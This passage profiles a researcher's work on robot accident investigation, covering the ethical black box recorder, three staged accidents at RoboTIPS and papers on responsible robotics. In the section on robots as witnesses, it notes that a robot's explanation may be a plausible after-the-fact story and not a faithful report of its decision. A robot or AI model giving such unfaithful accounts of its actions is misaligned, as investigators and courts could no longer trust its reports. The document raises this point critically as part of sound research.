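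None of the three gaps seems to have closed. The draft has no section on crowds, social norms or abuse, although the sections on collisions and mental stress may address parts of the problem. The committee removed the clauses on person carriers, and the draft sets no requirements for transporting people, so a machine like Qolo would lose the coverage it had in 2014. The draft also sets no requirements for robots in road traffic, such as DustCart.

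*Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) still found "few, if any, applicable standards for robots in public spaces". Its panel fell back on the 2014 edition and a specification for industrial robots, and made its own test objects. These included a hiking pole, models of a five-year-old child standing and squatting, and a chrome pipe representing the leg of a charcoal grill, which is so thin and shiny that even safety laser scanners have trouble detecting it.

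## What did he do on RoboTIPS at Oxford, and what is his role now?

After working at EPFL on keeping robots from hurting people, Salvini joined the RoboTIPS project at Oxford in summer 2021, where he worked on what should happen after a robot has hurt someone. The project ran from March 2019 to February 2024 on a fellowship from EPSRC, a British research council, according to RoboTIPS. Marina Jirotka, professor of human centred computing at Oxford, held the fellowship and led the project. Her co-investigator was Alan Winfield, professor of robot ethics at the University of the West of England (UWE) and a co-founder of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory.

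The plan for RoboTIPS predated Salvini's arrival. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) started from the premise that robot accidents are inevitable, and that social robots work outside the safety cages used in industry. According to UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, the team planned to build a data recorder, which they thought the law should require in all robots, and to test it by staging three accidents. Salvini's job was to work with Jirotka on policy and responsibility, and with the whole team on the staged accidents.

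### What the ethical black box records

Winfield and Jirotka had proposed the recorder in 2017 and called it an ethical black box, after the flight recorder in an aircraft. Salvini co-authored the draft standard that Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) published in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. They chose the word "ethical" because they think it irresponsible to deploy a social robot without such a recorder.

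The box records, with dates and times, the robot's sensor readings, the commands sent to its motors, the positions the motors actually reached, and the robot's decisions, ideally with the reasons for them. An investigator can compare the commands with the positions to see whether an arm hit someone because the software ordered the movement or because a motor failed. The records may include camera images and sound clips, and the team told the World Economic Forum (2022) that a box could also store brainwave activity if a robot acted on it. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

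Data flow only from the robot to the box, so that the box cannot affect the robot's behaviour. The draft also proposes using the box to let a robot answer "Why did you just do that?", but according to a footnote, the robot would then have to read its own box, which breaks the one-way rule.

The draft makes every entry about the robot's operation optional, including its decisions, except for times and a checksum (a short code that reveals errors in a record). Some freedom makes sense because robots have different sensors, but a manufacturer could comply while recording almost nothing useful. This type of checksum detects accidental corruption but not tampering, since anyone who altered a record could compute a new one. That matters if the company holding the data may be at fault. Winfield (2022), in *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box*, called the draft incomplete and asked for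 comments.

### The care robot

The pandemic closed the Bristol laboratory just as the team was ready to stage its first accident, so they rehearsed the scenario online, once as a radio play. Salvini and Anouk van Maris, a research fellow in Bristol, settled the final details in time for a pilot in April 2022.

The method is close to improvised theatre. Volunteers play the victim and the witnesses without learning lines. Only the victim knows the whole plot, so the others first see the accident during the performance. The investigators arrive afterwards, knowing only what type of robot was involved. They inspect the scene, question the witnesses and read the robot's data.

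In the first scenario, an elderly person lives alone with a Pepper robot that fetches drinks, gives reminders about medicine and should call for help if its user stops moving. A neighbour finds the person on the floor. The robot is wandering about and has not raised the alarm.

Lars Kunze and Keri Grieman, both from Oxford, investigated the pilot. Winfield wrote that they correctly worked out the robot's part by comparing its data with testimony that was "not always reliable". For the full event on 15 July 2022, the team brought in an expert on accident investigation and another on robot safety, who also reached the right answer, according to RoboTIPS (2025).

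That answer is harder to find. Winfield withheld it after the pilot to avoid spoiling the second performance. The team then said it was drafting a full report for an open-access journal, but the report does not seem to have appeared. Without it, an outsider cannot tell which log entries mattered, or whether the witnesses alone would have been enough.

### The robot dog

On 21 June 2023, at the Responsible Technology Institute in Oxford, the team investigated psychological harm to a young girl who had grown attached to her robotic dog. The attachment became addictive and stressful for several reasons, including a software virus that changed how the dog behaved.

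The team staged only the investigation, not the harm to the girl, for ethical and practical reasons. The investigators used the testimony and the recorded data to find the cause of the dog's misbehaviour. RoboTIPS thanks eleven participants in the rehearsal and the event but does not identify which were the investigators.

This was a harder test for the black box than the one with Pepper, because the box does not record this kind of injury. A log can show that the dog began to act differently on a certain day, but not that the girl stopped sleeping, or whether she would have become just as attached to a dog without a virus. For that, an investigator depends on the family, and probably on a psychologist.

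### The exoskeleton

The team had planned to use a bionic prosthesis after the dog, but chose an upper-body exoskeleton instead. They staged the accident in Bristol on 21 February 2024. Salvini co-authored a full account of it, *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024).

The machine, made by Tribonix, weighs 6.2 kilograms and helps its wearer lift up to 6 kilograms. Sensors pick up electrical activity in the biceps and triceps, and the software uses it to decide when to drive the elbow motors. Once a second, the black box recorded twelve values: the muscle readings and resulting decisions, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

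Paul, a warehouse worker, wears the exoskeleton to lift containers onto high shelves. Mike scans the labels and supervises him. They argue and scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul used the machine's strength to push him. Paul says Mike was goading him and denies pushing anyone. Mike goes home. Paul's manager and colleagues urge him to take a break, but he goes back to work without waiting for another supervisor. A box then falls on his face, and a colleague finds him unconscious. The paramedic cannot move Paul's injured arm because the exoskeleton has gone stiff, and it takes some time to remove.

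Carl Macrae, a professor at Nottingham who specialises in accident investigation, led the inquiry with Jack Hughes. They interviewed Paul, Mike, the second supervisor, the manager, the paramedic and an expert representing the manufacturer before turning to the log. They soon realised they had two accidents to explain.

They never settled the first question. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms at the time of the scuffle, which favoured Paul. But an unscripted fault had stopped the box from recording the muscle sensors that day, so they had little confidence in this evidence. Even a complete log might not have helped much, because a shove can last less than a second and fall between two readings, and a man can push with his shoulder while his elbows stay still.

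The data mattered much more in the investigation of the second accident. The manager thought that Paul had been too upset to control the machine. Paul remembered that it had stopped responding and that he could not raise his hands to protect his face. In the log, every value dropped to zero when he fell, and the investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power. They were right, because the team had disconnected it as planned, while the volunteer was not moving a box. The investigators also faulted Paul for ignoring the advice to stop and for working unsupervised.

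The paper calls the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power loss, but a page later it recommends adding a regular "heartbeat" signal to the box, because a record full of zeros could mean that either the robot or the recorder has failed. The later, more cautious reading seems better. Paul's memory of a dead machine supported the data, and the investigators would have had less reason to be so sure if he had remembered nothing.

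Macrae and Hughes made four recommendations. Co-workers should keep a minimum distance from the wearer, and a senior manager's instruction to stop or to wait for a supervisor should be binding. The exoskeleton should have a fail-safe to stop it freezing under load, and an alarm for when the muscle sensors fail. The unscripted fault prompted the recommendation for an alarm, which is a good argument for using real machines. None of the recommendations deals with getting an injured person out of the exoskeleton quickly, although this had delayed the paramedic.

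Afterwards the investigators said they should have read the log before the interviews, to ask sharper questions. They also saw a risk in reading it first, because a log can be persuasive even when it records only part of what happened. They had found the data hard to interpret and asked for a tool to display it. Winfield had such a tool ready to present by the project's closing event in June 2024.

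### The limits of a staged accident

The exoskeleton paper claims a "critical role" for the black box. The experiment does not establish this, because nobody investigated the same accident without the data. A fairer test would give two teams the same witnesses but give the log to only one team. The researchers could run it fairly easily with the scenarios they already have.

The paper lists some of the other limits. The staging is not strictly repeatable. Two people did in a day what a larger team would do over weeks or months, and neither was an expert on exoskeletons. Macrae was not quite an outsider either, as he had co-written the 2020 paper that made the case for such investigations.

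Volunteers are also easier to investigate than the people in a real accident. The bystanders were really surprised, so their mistakes may be realistic, but the victim knew the plot and had no concussion or compensation claim. Tribonix lent its machine and helped to plan the day, and a co-author of the paper played the manufacturer's expert. A company facing a lawsuit might hand over its data late or not at all. An insurer also cannot use three invented accidents to estimate how often real ones will happen, information that Salvini and his co-authors had found missing in 2016.

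### Robots as witnesses

The investigators treated the robot's data as an exhibit. Salvini then asked what would change if a robot could give its own account in words. In *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*, Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues imagine a care robot beside an unconscious woman and a delivery robot near a crime scene. Either robot might be able to describe what it did and what the people there did.

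They argue that a robot cannot testify because it is neither a natural nor a legal person. A court might still accept the robot's account as evidence, treating it as another way of presenting its stored data. They are concerned about how much weight a judge would give that evidence.

One problem is that engineers design these explanations for other purposes, such as winning users' trust. In an example the paper takes from cars, a manufacturer that wants to limit its liability might set a drowsiness alarm to go off at the first faint sign, and the alarm would later look like proof that the driver was falling asleep. A robot's explanation may also be a plausible account generated after the event rather than a faithful report of how it reached its decision. A lawyer can cross-examine a human witness but needs an expert on the particular model to challenge a robot's explanation. Poor defendants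 can't afford one, and the best expert may work for a manufacturer that is a party to the case. Judges who know little about AI may also trust a machine more than a person, because they know that people lie and forget.

Salvini and his co-authors conclude that investigators should never rely on robot evidence alone and should always be able to extract the raw data. This seems right, and it gives the black box a clearer purpose than the draft standard did, which is to check the robot's reports about itself.

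Their case for having robot witnesses at all is weaker. They argue that as robots take over public work, more accidents will happen with no human present. They cite a survey about Molly, an imaginary girl whom an empty self-driving car hits when nobody is looking. 73% of respondents expected a ban on driving software that could not recall such an event. But a good log would satisfy those respondents without the car needing to talk.

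The paper ends with the question of whether robots should have a duty to report and intervene, even at the expense of privacy. Separating the cases would help. Few people would object to a car that calls an ambulance for Molly, but a home assistant that reports its owner's drinking or depression, which the paper also discusses, would be an informer. The paper raises the question of surveillance but proposes no limit to the duty.

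### Robots as things witnessed

The other half of the paper is about how people describe robots. Investigators the RoboTIPS team interviewed said witnesses talk about social robots as if they were alive, calling them shy or saying they behaved oddly. An investigator then has to translate these descriptions into something a machine can do.

The habit also affects what witnesses did at the time. Someone who thinks a robot doesn't want them in the room may step back, and that step may be part of the accident. So an investigator can't simply discard a witness's talk of wants and moods, because the witness may have acted on it.

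The paper also suggests that a witness may not know whether they saw a robot or a person. It cites the Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, who found that people who saw an android with small, lifelike movements for about two seconds could not tell what it was. This extends Salvini's earlier worry about simulated human presence to investigations. Few such androids are in public places, so for now this is a much smaller problem for investigators than the shy robot.

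Salvini also worked on human control of automated decisions. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems*, a 2023 paper from the same Oxford group, examines a system that predicts falls among elderly people, the software behind two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and systems that monitor drivers. In the fall-prediction case, the people running the system could not agree which step was the "decision" a human had to oversee.

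### His present role

Salvini continued the project's work after its funding ended. At the closing event, he presented a framework to help robot developers anticipate problems and understand digital rights and obligations, along with early findings from an unfinished user study (RoboTIPS, 2024). He presented the exoskeleton paper at a robot ethics conference that summer. In February 2025, he and Winfield presented the accident work in Paris, as Winfield (2025) reports in *Paris conference on Safe and Ethical AI*.

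The Responsible Technology Institute's *Team* page lists Salvini as an academic visitor who "was senior researcher" on RoboTIPS. An older page on the RoboTIPS site calls him a senior researcher, but the project finished in 2024, which fits the institute's past tense better. Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna also has a profile of him, but it lists no publications after 2018 and is not evidence of a current post there. No source lists any other current position for him.

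### Two papers by many hands

His two latest publications are group statements that grew out of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in September 2023. Neither identifies his contribution.

*A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025) has 31 authors, listed alphabetically. It defines responsible robotics as the idea that everyone involved in developing, deploying, using and maintaining robots must act responsibly toward everyone the robots affect. The responsibility belongs to people, not to the machines. The paper also rejects the view that a robot is just AI with a body. Many robots contain no AI, and a person who dislikes a robot in the street cannot uninstall it.

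Much of the road map lists values, from dignity and privacy to sustainability, and gaps for others to fill. The more useful passages are about conflicts between values. For example, making a robot fully predictable also makes it easier to abuse in a public place. The authors also compare two systems that tell a vehicle where it is. One works 99% of the time but never detects its failures. The other works only 90% of the time but detects 99% of its failures, so it misleads the vehicle about 0.1% of the time instead of 1%. They complain that the inventors of the first system are much more likely to be published in a leading journal.

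Their list of gaps includes the reporting of irresponsible incidents and cheaper insurance for responsibly made robots, both close to Salvini's own subjects. They admit that they write mostly from rich Western countries and do not cover the law. Leaving out the law is odd, because they want legislators and regulators to fill many of the gaps.

In *Responsible Humanoids*, Lemaignan and colleagues apply the road map to humanoid robots. They think enthusiasm for these machines far exceeds what they can do and that few real uses exist so far, though they accept that a humanlike form helps in robots for autistic children. People come to trust a robot with a face and a gaze before it has shown that it is reliable. When a humanoid makes eye contact, it is also collecting data, and people nearby cannot easily refuse. A two-legged machine uses energy just to stay upright and can fall on someone, a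 risk that existing standards do not properly cover.

Some of these objections, such as the mining of rare earths for motors or the difficulty of repairs, apply to any advanced robot. The twelve authors are also inconsistent about price. They warn that high costs will limit humanoids to wealthy institutions, but also report that one model now sells for $16,000 and that falling prices are opening up the market.

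They do not quite answer the question in their subtitle, whether a responsible humanoid is a contradiction in terms. They assign responsibility to the companies, researchers and regulators around the robot rather than to the robot, which implies that a responsible humanoid is possible. They argue more firmly that nobody ever debated or justified making the human form the default for robots, and they want the field to keep building other shapes.
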